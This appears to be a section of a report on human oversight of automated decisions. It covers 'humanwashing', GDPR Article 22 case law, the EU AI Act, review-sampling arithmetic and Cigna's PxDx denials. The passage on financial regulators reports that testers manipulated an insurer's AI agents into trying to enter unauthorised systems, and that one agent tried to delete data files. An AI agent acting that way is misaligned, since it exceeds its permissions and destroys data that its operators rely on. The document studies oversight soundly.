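The auditor compares the organisation's policies, roles and records with the standard and looks at samples. If the telephone company's procedure requires a trained clerk to review each refusal on the same day, the auditor might pull 25 files and check that each contains a clerk's name and the right date. Weber's file could pass this check, because a clerk did confirm her refusal that day. The auditor is checking whether the company follows its procedure and has no particular reason to compare birth dates.

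A certificate is still useful to later applicants because it indicates that somebody is responsible for the system and that the company has a routine for dealing with faults. If a complaint exposes the name-matching fault, the standard requires the company to consider whether it exists elsewhere. An outsider can also learn more about decisions from the certificate if the company has set a target, such as clerks catching 80 percent of seeded errors, because the auditor can then ask for the results. But a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether the company has such a target.

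The customer also needs to know who holds the certificate and what it covers. If the supplier of the credit software holds it, it covers how the supplier manages its AI, not how the telephone company's clerks do their work. The Financial Stability Board describes a similar limit in the documents suppliers publish about their models. These may explain how a supplier built a system without showing a firm how to integrate it safely.

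### The charge of humanwashing

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare talk of a "human in the loop" with greenwashing, in which companies make themselves look more environmentally friendly than they are. They start from the premise that people worry about errors and bias in AI decisions, and that developers and lawmakers offer a human reviewer as protection.

The next premise is that the phrase "in the loop" describes almost nothing of what the reviewer does. It makes sense for a remotely controlled machine, where an operator reads the sensors, sends commands, and sees their effect in new readings. A clerk who confirms Weber's refusal gets no such feedback and may never learn that it was wrong. Wilson and colleagues add that in everyday use, someone kept "in the loop" by a colleague receives information but normally doesn't have to act on it.

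The argument also depends on reviewers being unable to do the job. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person supposedly supervises a system but cannot in practice judge independently. The person may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. The telephone company's clerks have the authority to reverse a refusal but neither the time nor the evidence to know when they should.

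The premise that adding a person does not reliably improve decisions is more contestable. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination lost accuracy where the AI was better than people and gained where it was not, so the premise holds for some systems and fails for others. The benchmark is also demanding. If the software alone gets 80 percent of cases right, a clerk alone 90 percent and the two together 88 percent, the combination does worse than the clerk alone, but adding the clerk still improves on the software. A comparison on the same file also does not cover an appeal in which Weber sends in proof of her identity.

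Finally, a company can benefit from having a reviewer even if the review achieves nothing. Wilson and colleagues point out that some data protection rights apply only to solely automated decisions, which gives companies a reason to include a person in the process. How far that works depends on what the law counts as a human decision. Wilson and colleagues also cite Ben Green's argument that oversight policies allow public agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. If this is right, having a named reviewer can reassure the public without changing the decisions, and may even lead an organisation to use a system it would otherwise have rejected.

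The argument shows that this can happen, as it nearly did in Australia's Robodebt scheme, but not how often. Kasneci and Kasneci do not estimate how common fictional oversight is, and Wilson and colleagues propose surveys and workplace observation to find out what reviewers actually do. The word "humanwashing" suggests an intention to look good, but the telephone company arrived at its 90-second reviews without anyone setting out to deceive. Wilson and colleagues advise asking what effect the reviewer is supposed to have and whether anyone has evidence of it, which is sound advice with or without such an intention.

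### Why somebody should answer for the decision anyway

Defenders of naming a responsible person can reply that this person must answer for wrong decisions as well as catch errors, and that software cannot answer for them. Weber needs someone who can explain the decision to her, admit the mistake and order the company to correct it. If the same manager keeps receiving complaints about mistaken identity, that manager also has a motive to get the name matching fixed. Kasneci and Kasneci criticize nominal reviewers, but they too recommend naming someone responsible for a system's safety from end to end.

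This reply is convincing when applied to the head of customer credit, who can change the refusal threshold, hire more clerks or withdraw the system. Making the head accountable may well reduce errors. The reply is weak when applied to the clerks, who can do none of these things. Holding a clerk responsible for Weber's refusal mainly gives the company someone to blame and protects the manager who allowed 90 seconds per case. The reply also does not justify telling customers that a person checks each decision, because the head of credit may never have opened their files.

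### The financial regulators' position

In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board questioned the use of a human in the loop to govern AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

Much of the regulators' concern is about AI agents, systems that carry out actions in other software, such as changing a record or placing an order. Even at 30 seconds per approval, a person would need more than 83 hours to approve the actions of an agent that takes 10,000 a day. These systems are also improving quickly. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months in 2019 and every four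 months by 2024. According to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, Breeden told the same audience that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic".

Many in the industry have similar doubts. At three roundtables with banks and insurers, several participants wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on the outcomes of whole systems (Bank of England, 2026). Members of the Bank's AI Consortium, most of them from financial and technology firms, debated whether a human in the loop is still sufficient as systems become more complex (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Some also doubted the stop switch, because switching off a faulty system could block payments across the financial system. Firms save money when they need fewer approvals, so their agreement is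 weaker support for the regulators' view than it looks.

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board suggested that, for highly autonomous systems, people should decide how much autonomy to allow, set limits and manage the overall effects. According to The Asian Banker, this is because reviewing each decision is difficult to scale up. Under the draft, machines could also do most of the monitoring, while firms and individuals would keep ultimate accountability.

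The final guidance of 15 October put more weight on human approval. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the guidance calls for closer oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers that require an agent to seek a person's approval. The Financial Stability Board also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case in the final report from a large life insurer. During testing, people could manipulate the insurer's agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. Holding an executive accountable would not restore files deleted in live use, which is a good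 reason to require approval first.

The guidance is voluntary and addressed to financial firms, but the telephone company could borrow its approach. The head of credit would answer for the whole process, and a clerk would have to approve any refusal where the applicant's name matches a debtor's but the birth date is missing or different. If that applied to 20 of the 400 daily refusals, the clerks' ten hours would allow 30 minutes for each, including Weber's. But such a rule covers only the kinds of error the company anticipated, so applicants wrongly refused for other reasons would still need a way to appeal.

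## What the law counts as a real human decision

Some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions that software makes alone. If a signature were enough to make a decision count as human, any company could avoid those rights by paying a clerk to sign. Courts, lawmakers and regulators agree that a token contribution from a person isn't enough, but they leave a good deal open about what is.

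### The rule in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Deutsche Telekom's AI Manifesto follows this wording. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the SCHUFA ruling, that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so people don't have to invoke the right for it to apply.

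A company may still make a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards, and the CJEU held that these must include the same rights. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

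If the telephone company refuses Anna Weber without involving a clerk, it needs one of these exceptions. It would probably argue that automation is necessary for entering into contracts, which is a weak argument if clerks could decide the same applications at a reasonable cost. If an exception does allow the automated refusal, the company still owes Weber a human review afterwards. Without an exception, it breaks the rule even if it reviews every complaint carefully.

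If a clerk made the decision, Article 22 does not apply. The company then needs no exception, and Weber cannot use Article 22 to demand that a second person review her case. She may therefore have fewer rights if a careless clerk made the decision than if software did, so it matters a great deal whether the clerk's part in the decision was real.

### When a score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender negative information about her. OQ asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the actual decisions.

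The CJEU rejected this division of labour. It held that Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's software produced that probability automatically. The effects were significant because the German court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Calculating the score was therefore an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

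The judges were worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one. The credit agency would not have to explain the score, because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it, because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

After this ruling, having a person make the final decision no longer guarantees that Article 22 does not apply. But the CJEU did not define "strongly" or give a figure for it. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores looks much like the banks in the case, but it is unclear whether a bank that refuses 70 is drawing strongly on the score. The override rate, which a company might treat as a matter of efficiency, can therefore become evidence in court.

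It is also unclear how far the ruling applies within a single company. SCHUFA calculated the score and someone else used it, whereas Weber's telephone company does both. The company has all the information and can explain the refusal, so the gap that troubled the judges does not exist here. Their broad reading of "decision" could still cover an internal score, but a court would more naturally start with what the clerk did.

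### Uber's two reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined that on 4 April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision in each case. Under Uber's internal protocols, they had to analyse other facts as well as the software's information. On paper, this was a better review than the telephone company's.

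For three of the four drivers, the court nevertheless found that the decisions were solely automated and that Uber had infringed Article 22. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Uber had told all four that the deactivation was final. Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers, reports that the judges considered the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act" and overturned the lower court on this point.

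The remaining driver lost on the same question. Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened. The software and the company were the same, so the comparison shows how much weight the judges gave to contact with the driver before the decision. They did not find that the interview was fair or that the fraud had happened, and the ruling does not make an interview compulsory. A reviewer could examine a case thoroughly from documents, but the company would then need another way to prove that the review was thorough.

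The outcome depended on what Uber could show about its reviewers' work. They may have worked more carefully than the court could see, but the GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply. A telephone company whose only record of a review is a click on "confirm" would be in a similar position.

The ruling is consistent with guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that, under these guidelines, human intervention must be more than symbolic and must come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision. Lecture slides by Zwenne (2022) quote another passage, which says that a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account in the final decision. What the reviewer considers therefore matters as well as the reviewer's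 powers.

### What an explanation must make possible

To contest a decision, a person has to know what it was based on. The CJEU dealt with this in 2025 in a case much like Weber's (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The agency later gave CK information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

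The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a mathematical formula or a description of every step in the calculation is not enough. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. CK needed the explanation because she could hardly state her view or contest the refusal without understanding the reasons for it.

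If the telephone company told Weber that it would have accepted her without the unpaid debts, she would know that something was wrong, because she has none. To prove it, she would want to see the record behind the refusal. The CJEU treats access to that record as part of a separate right to check one's own data. But the debts on the record are her namesake's, and the company might refuse to show them to her. Under the ruling, if the company believes that the information contains other people's data or trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much Weber may see.

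This takes time. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK a proper explanation. The CJEU ruled more than five years later, and the Austrian court then had to apply that ruling.

People may also have no right to this explanation when a human takes the final decision. In the Uber litigation, the Amsterdam court limited the right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises that reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally takes, and notes that the Austrian data protection authority took a wider view in 2020. The CJEU's answer in CK's case did not resolve the disagreement, because it concerned automated decisions under Article 22.

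### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap because its duties apply whether or not a decision is fully automated. Its main rules on human oversight cover systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in employment and credit assessment. Eightfold, which ranks people for jobs at Deutsche Telekom, and the software that estimates how likely Weber is to pay would probably both count as high-risk.

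Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, providers must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations.

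Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. If a supplier builds an override button and the telephone company forbids its clerks to use it, the telephone company is responsible for the failure. The supplier's design may fall short of Article 14 if it shows clerks only a name and a recommendation.

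Neither article requires a person to approve each decision, except that remote biometric identification generally needs confirmation by two people. A company could therefore meet its oversight duties by monitoring automated refusals and still break Article 22 of the GDPR, because no one judged the individual applicants. Conversely, a clerk might make real decisions using a high-risk system that its provider never designed for proper oversight.

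Article 14 of the Act lists what overseers must be able to do, but the Act sets no maximum caseload, minimum time per case or required detection rate for reviewers. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody specifies how to meet or enforce the requirement for a competent person with authority. That complaint is fair about reviewers' daily work but goes too far for providers.

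Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. It applies if a deployer makes a decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Metikoš objected in 2023 that the Commission's draft contained no such right. Because Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" an output, Weber could use it even if a clerk had genuinely decided her case. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and it does not entitle her to a new decision.

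### A postponed timetable

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit assessment, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

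It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says that dates not specifically addressed by the amendment are unchanged, which would mean that Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A company that receives a request today could argue that its system does not yet legally count as high-risk. Until a court or the Commission settles this, the GDPR gives people like Weber a more certain legal basis.

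### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether they will pay. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but it lets ministers do so by regulation.

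The Act also changes the legal consequences of a decision counting as automated. In the EU, a significant automated decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. British law now generally permits such decisions, with tighter restrictions for sensitive data, as long as the company informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A British telephone company may therefore refuse Weber automatically, so it has less reason to pretend that a clerk decided. It still has some reason, because it owes her these safeguards only if no person was meaningfully involved.

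In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and asked for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. It also criticised technology companies' freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify or prevent harm. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports the committee's view that putting a person into the process does not by itself make their involvement meaningful. The committee argued that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

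This test is demanding, and arguably more exact than the Act's own wording, but it is a non-binding recommendation. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Five conditions

Taken together, these sources point to five conditions for a real human decision, though no single law contains them all.

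| Condition | Main basis | What the clerk in Weber's case would need |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | GDPR guidelines, AI Act | Power to accept an applicant whom the system has refused |
| Competence | GDPR guidelines, AI Act | Training in how the name matching can go wrong |
| Information | GDPR guidelines, Joint Committee on Human Rights | Both birth dates, as well as the words "unpaid debts" |
| Time | Crick, and perhaps "support" in the AI Act | More than the present 90 seconds, or a screen that makes the check quicker |
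| Independence | Joint Committee on Human Rights, and in part the AI Act's rule on automation bias | A view based on the evidence, and freedom to disagree with the system |

Authority and competence have the firmest legal basis. Time has the weakest, because its source is Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, who adds it as a condition from engineering. Crick says reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their judgement in the time available. But a court could hardly ignore time, because a clerk who has 90 seconds to find a birth date and needs four minutes effectively lacks the information too.

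Independence is the hardest to prove, because a reviewer who has seen the machine's recommendation can sincerely agree with it. The law's expectations of reviewers are separate from whether reviewers in experiments manage to judge for themselves.

### The clerk who never overrides

Suppose one of the telephone company's clerks has formal authority to reverse any refusal but has never done so. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets a minimum number of overrides. A few agreements in a row prove little, because the system may have been right each time.

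If a clerk confirmed every refusal for a whole year, a court would have good reason to doubt that the clerk was making decisions, especially if the company's only evidence of review was the clerk's clicks, as the Uber ruling suggests. At 200 refusals a day over 220 working days, the clerk would handle 44,000 cases. Even if the system erred in only 0.5 percent of them, the clerk would have confirmed 220 wrong refusals. Notes of what the clerk checked, or calls to applicants, would help the company.

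Even if a clerk examines each file honestly, the CJEU's reasoning in SCHUFA could make the score a decision in itself if it still determines almost every outcome. The court did not say whether careful staff at the lender would have changed its answer. Clerks may rarely override a score because the system is very accurate or because they are very deferential, and the court did not explain how to treat these cases differently.

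### The reviewer who sees only the score

If a reviewer receives only a score of 31 out of 100 and a button marked "refuse", the decision would almost certainly count as automated in the EU. Under the guidelines, a human decision-maker should take other factors into account, and this reviewer has none. Even full authority and excellent training would not help, because the reviewer has no other information to assess. The British instruction to consider the extent of profiling supports the same conclusion.

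Companies can avoid such an obvious failure by having the system add a short reason to its score, such as the "unpaid debts" on the screen of Weber's clerk. But that reason comes from the faulty match. The clerk is still neither informed nor independent enough to pass the committee's test. Under Article 22, the company could reply that the clerk considered a reason as well as a number. The better view is that information that only repeats the system's conclusion is not another factor, but neither CJEU ruling settles this.

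### The reversal that comes after the harm

Suppose the system refuses Weber on Monday without a clerk's involvement. Three weeks later, a careful employee reads her appeal, sees the two birth dates and offers her the contract. This employee may meet all five conditions, but Monday's refusal is still an automated decision because it took effect before anyone had judged her case. The later review fulfils her right to human intervention, but even a careful review can't provide the exception the company needed on Monday.

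The company may also have responded within the time the law allows. The GDPR generally gives it a month to tell a person what it has done about such a request, and up to two more months for complex ones. That delay may be tolerable for someone waiting for a telephone, but a driver who loses an account can lose a season's income in that time. In the Uber case, the interview that persuaded the court took place before the deactivation.

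Weber can claim compensation if an infringement of the GDPR has caused her damage. A wrong refusal is not automatically an infringement, since a company can follow every rule on automated decisions and still misjudge someone. Her strongest argument would be that the company broke the requirement to keep personal data accurate when it attached another person's debts to her. An applicant whose file was accurate but who was refused because of a badly chosen threshold would find it harder to win compensation.

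### People no reviewer sees

It is also unclear how Article 22 applies when software decides which cases reach a person. In the earlier hypothetical vacancy, a recruiter reads 20 of 200 applications and never opens the other 180. A human chose whom to hire, but the ranking determined that the 180 would be rejected, which seems to fit the preamble's example of online recruitment without human intervention. The company might answer that the recruiter set the criteria. But nobody judged those 180 applicants individually, so the argument for treating their rejection as an automated decision looks stronger.

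Article 22 applies only when a decision's effect is significant, so it is also unclear how it applies to small decisions that add up. In a collective action against Uber, the foundation WIE International alleges that the company breaches Article 22 by using software to set drivers' pay for each ride and allocate rides without human intervention. One badly paid ride may hardly matter to a driver, but thousands of them determine a year's earnings, and Article 22 does not specify whether a court should assess the effect of a single ride or of a year's rides together.

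## How many wrong decisions a review can find

Even a clerk who meets every legal condition for a real decision can correct only the errors they recognise in the files that reach them. The arithmetic below shows how many errors this leaves uncorrected, using illustrative figures for the telephone company.

Suppose the company no longer has clerks sign every refusal. Its system refuses 400 applicants a day by itself, or 100,000 in 250 working days, and 2 percent of these refusals are wrong. Clerks recheck a random 5 percent of all refusals after the letters have gone out, and they recognise 60 percent of the wrong ones they see.

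Errors found = decisions × error rate × share reviewed × detection rate

= 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 60

The system has wrongly refused 2,000 people. The sample contains 100 of them, and the clerks find 60. The other 1,940 stay refused unless they complain.

The clerks also read 4,900 correct refusals. If they reverse 3 percent of those, they spoil 147 decisions. They have then made 207 changes, of which 71 percent were mistakes, and the company has 2,087 wrong decisions instead of 2,000. Even a false alarm rate of 3 percent does this much damage because 49 of every 50 decisions in the sample are correct.

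### Which number matters most

Doubling any of the four numbers in the formula doubles the errors found, but some can increase more than others. Perfect detection would raise the errors found from 60 to 100, while reviewing every refusal would raise them to 1,200. The effect on the total number of wrong decisions is quite different.

| Change to the example | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions that stand |
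|---|---|---|---|
| No review at all | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Starting figures | 60 | 147 | 2,087 |
| Clerks review 10% of refusals | 120 | 294 | 2,174 |
| Clerks review every refusal | 1,200 | 2,940 | 3,740 |
| Clerks recognise 90% of errors | 90 | 147 | 2,057 |
| Clerks wrongly reverse only 1% | 60 | 49 | 1,989 |
| The system errs in only 1% of cases | 30 | 149 | 1,119 |
| Clerks pick 5,000 files of which 10% are wrong | 300 | 135 | 1,835 |

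This review helps only if the false alarm rate stays below about 1.2 percent (60 divided by 4,900). Above that, every additional file the clerks read makes the expected result worse.

Halving the system's error rate prevents more wrong decisions than any of the changes to the review. It also makes the review harder to justify, because the clerks then have fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. With these clerks, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if more than about 4.8 percent of the files they read contain a wrong decision. The company can reach that level by selecting files that are more likely to contain errors, such as those with doubtful name matches.

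These totals treat missing an error, which leaves Anna Weber without a contract, as no worse than reversing a correct refusal, which loses the company a handset. With the starting figures, the review is worth having if correcting a wrong refusal matters at least two and a half times as much as avoiding a wrong acceptance. Weber and the company's finance department would probably disagree about whether it does.

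*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) contains a similar calculation for language models that check the work of other AI systems. When the checking models also received a detailed record of how the work was done, the share of errors they missed fell from 1.4 percent to zero, but their false alarm rate rose from 39 to 60 percent. Over 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer missed errors and 105 more false alarms. The detailed record is worth using only if a missed error does at least about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. Human reviewers may have very different rates, but a company has to make the same comparison for them.

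### How large a sample has to be

Reviewing a 5 percent sample can't correct many individual cases, but even one case may be enough to reveal a fault the company didn't know about. If a clerk discovers that the system has confused Weber with her namesake, the company has a reason to search all its refusals for the same mistake.

If a fault affects a share *p* of refusals, the chance that one random file is free of it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* files are all free of it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95 percent chance of meeting the fault at least once, that product must fall to 0.05, which gives

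*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or about 3 / *p*

Medical researchers use the same formula to plan drug trials. *A pilot study of safety of sulfamethoxazole, trimethoprim and guaifenesin* used it for an adverse reaction expected in 6 percent of patients and got a sample size of 48.4 patients. For 99 percent certainty, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.6.

Reviewers can read a wrong decision without noticing the error. If clerks recognise only 60 percent of the wrong refusals they read, the sample has to be about 1.7 times as large (1 / 0.6).

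| The fault affects | Files needed if clerks recognise every case | If they recognise 60% | If they recognise 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 refusal in 50 | 150 | 250 | 750 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |

The company's sample of 5,000 is just large enough to expose a fault that affects 1 refusal in 1,000. A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 harms ten people a year, and the clerks have only about a 26 percent chance of finding even one of those cases. If they recognise only 20 percent of such cases when they read them, even reading all 100,000 refusals would not give the company a 95 percent chance of finding one.

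The same arithmetic limits what a company can conclude when a review finds no errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the search was and how many patients it covered. If none of *n* patients had a reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3 / *n*, at 95 percent confidence. So if clerks find no mistaken identity in 300 files, it probably affects fewer than 1 percent of refusals, but that could still be almost 1,000 people a year. If the clerks recognise only 60 percent of such cases, the number could be almost 1,700.

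All this assumes a random sample. Reviewing suspicious files, as in the last row of the earlier table, corrects more errors per hour but does not show how common errors are in the rest. A company that wants both the extra corrections and an estimate of how common errors are has to divide its reviewers' time between suspicious files and a random sample.

### Errors that a single file does not show

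A detection rate of 60 percent is an average across different kinds of error, so clerks might recognise nearly every typing error and almost none of the errors described below, however carefully they read.

Bias against a group may be visible only in the totals, as with the district whose residents the system refused too often. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring system that invites 40 percent of male candidates and 30 percent of female candidates to interview. The provider expects every group's rate to be at least 80 percent of the highest, but the women's rate is only 75 percent of the men's.

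A system audit can find such a gap if it covers enough cases and the company knows which group each person belongs to. With ten men and ten women, the rates mean that four men and three women were invited, so inviting one more woman would close the gap. With a thousand of each, they mean 400 men and 300 women, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Someone still has to judge whether the gap is unfair, and the audit does not show which women the system should have invited. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) suggests giving reviewers some of this help while they work, through a monitor that alerts them to outputs that may be unfair. It describes better decisions as a possible benefit of the monitor, which does not establish that reviewers catch more wrong decisions.

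Reviewers also tend to miss a wrong input when they rely on it too. Weber's clerk is in this position, because the debts in the file would justify a refusal if they were Weber's. Auditors of the system may make the same mistake. If they compare 10,000 refusals with the payment records the system used, they will count Weber's as correct. They can find the error only by checking the records against something else, such as the debtor's birth date or the applicants' own documents.

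Slow changes among applicants are hard to notice because each week's files look much like the last week's. Suppose a large employer opens in a poor district, and residents with patchy payment histories start paying reliably. The system still relies on the old pattern, and so does a clerk who learned the job from its recommendations. A system audit can detect the change by comparing predictions with results over time. If the system predicted that 20 percent of its riskiest accepted customers would stop paying and only 8 percent did, the company is probably refusing too many people whose predicted risk is just above the limit.

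The hardest errors to find are refusals where nobody ever learns whether the applicant would have paid. Somebody could find the error in Weber's refusal by looking up the facts. But the system may refuse another applicant, whose records are accurate, because it estimates a 30 percent risk that they won't pay. To test that estimate, the company would have to give contracts to similar applicants and see how many paid, and it has refused them all. The company notices bad acceptances because they produce unpaid bills, whereas bad refusals don't appear in its accounts. If it keeps tightening the threshold, unpaid bills fall and the system appears to improve.

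An ordinary system audit cannot show how many refused applicants would have paid, because the company has no record of those results. The company could instead accept, say, 500 randomly chosen applicants whom the system would have refused, as an experiment. It would lose some handsets but learn how many of these applicants pay.

### Reviewer hours

If a proper check takes ten minutes, including looking up the debtor's birth date, the 5,000 files in the sample would take one clerk 833 hours, or about half a working year. That is about 14 hours for each of the 60 errors found. Checking all 100,000 refusals would take almost 16,700 hours, a year's full-time work for about ten people.

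The company's two clerks each have five hours a day for reviews, or 2,500 hours a year between them. The more files they read, the less time they have for each, so the detection rate is likely to fall. Gaube and colleagues write that an overseer can miss relevant cues because of insufficient presentation time, poorly designed interfaces or gaps in training.

Clerks might recognise 5 percent of errors in 90 seconds, 60 percent in ten minutes and 90 percent in half an hour. In their 2,500 hours, they would then find 100 errors by reading every refusal for 90 seconds, 180 by reading 15,000 refusals for ten minutes each, or 90 by reading 5,000 for half an hour each. Reading for ten minutes finds the most errors, although it has neither the highest coverage nor the highest detection rate. The best reading time depends on the detection rates, so a company has to measure its own, for instance with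 seeded errors.

### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. Internal documents showed that they spent an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each one. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 50,000 hours if each request had taken ten minutes.

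Many US states require insurers to have a company doctor review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. Cigna used software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to flag treatments that did not match an approved diagnosis. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds.

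The report also describes a financial reason for Cigna to keep reviews short. Former executives said that processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims without checking them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, too little to pay for an ordinary review.

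Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx was simple software and "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". According to Cigna, it covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94 percent of the claims it checks automatically, and leads to denials of less than 1 percent of all the company's claims. Patients have already had the treatment, and their doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code or appeal. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* (Becker's) adds that mismatched claims go to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time.

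These points put the denials in proportion, but they don't show how many were right. Whether matching codes counts as AI matters little here, because a doctor who signs 50 software-generated denials at once has the same problem either way.

Cigna also disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the report contains other evidence that reviews were very short. A company spreadsheet attributed 121,000 denials in January and February 2022 to one medical director. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays, they would have had an average of less than ten seconds per denial. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

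Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The court held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

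The court had to treat the patients' main allegations as true at that stage, so it did not find that the doctors had worked this way. It also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. Three of the six named plaintiffs could not pursue the claims about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that the software had not handled their cases, and they offered no evidence in reply.

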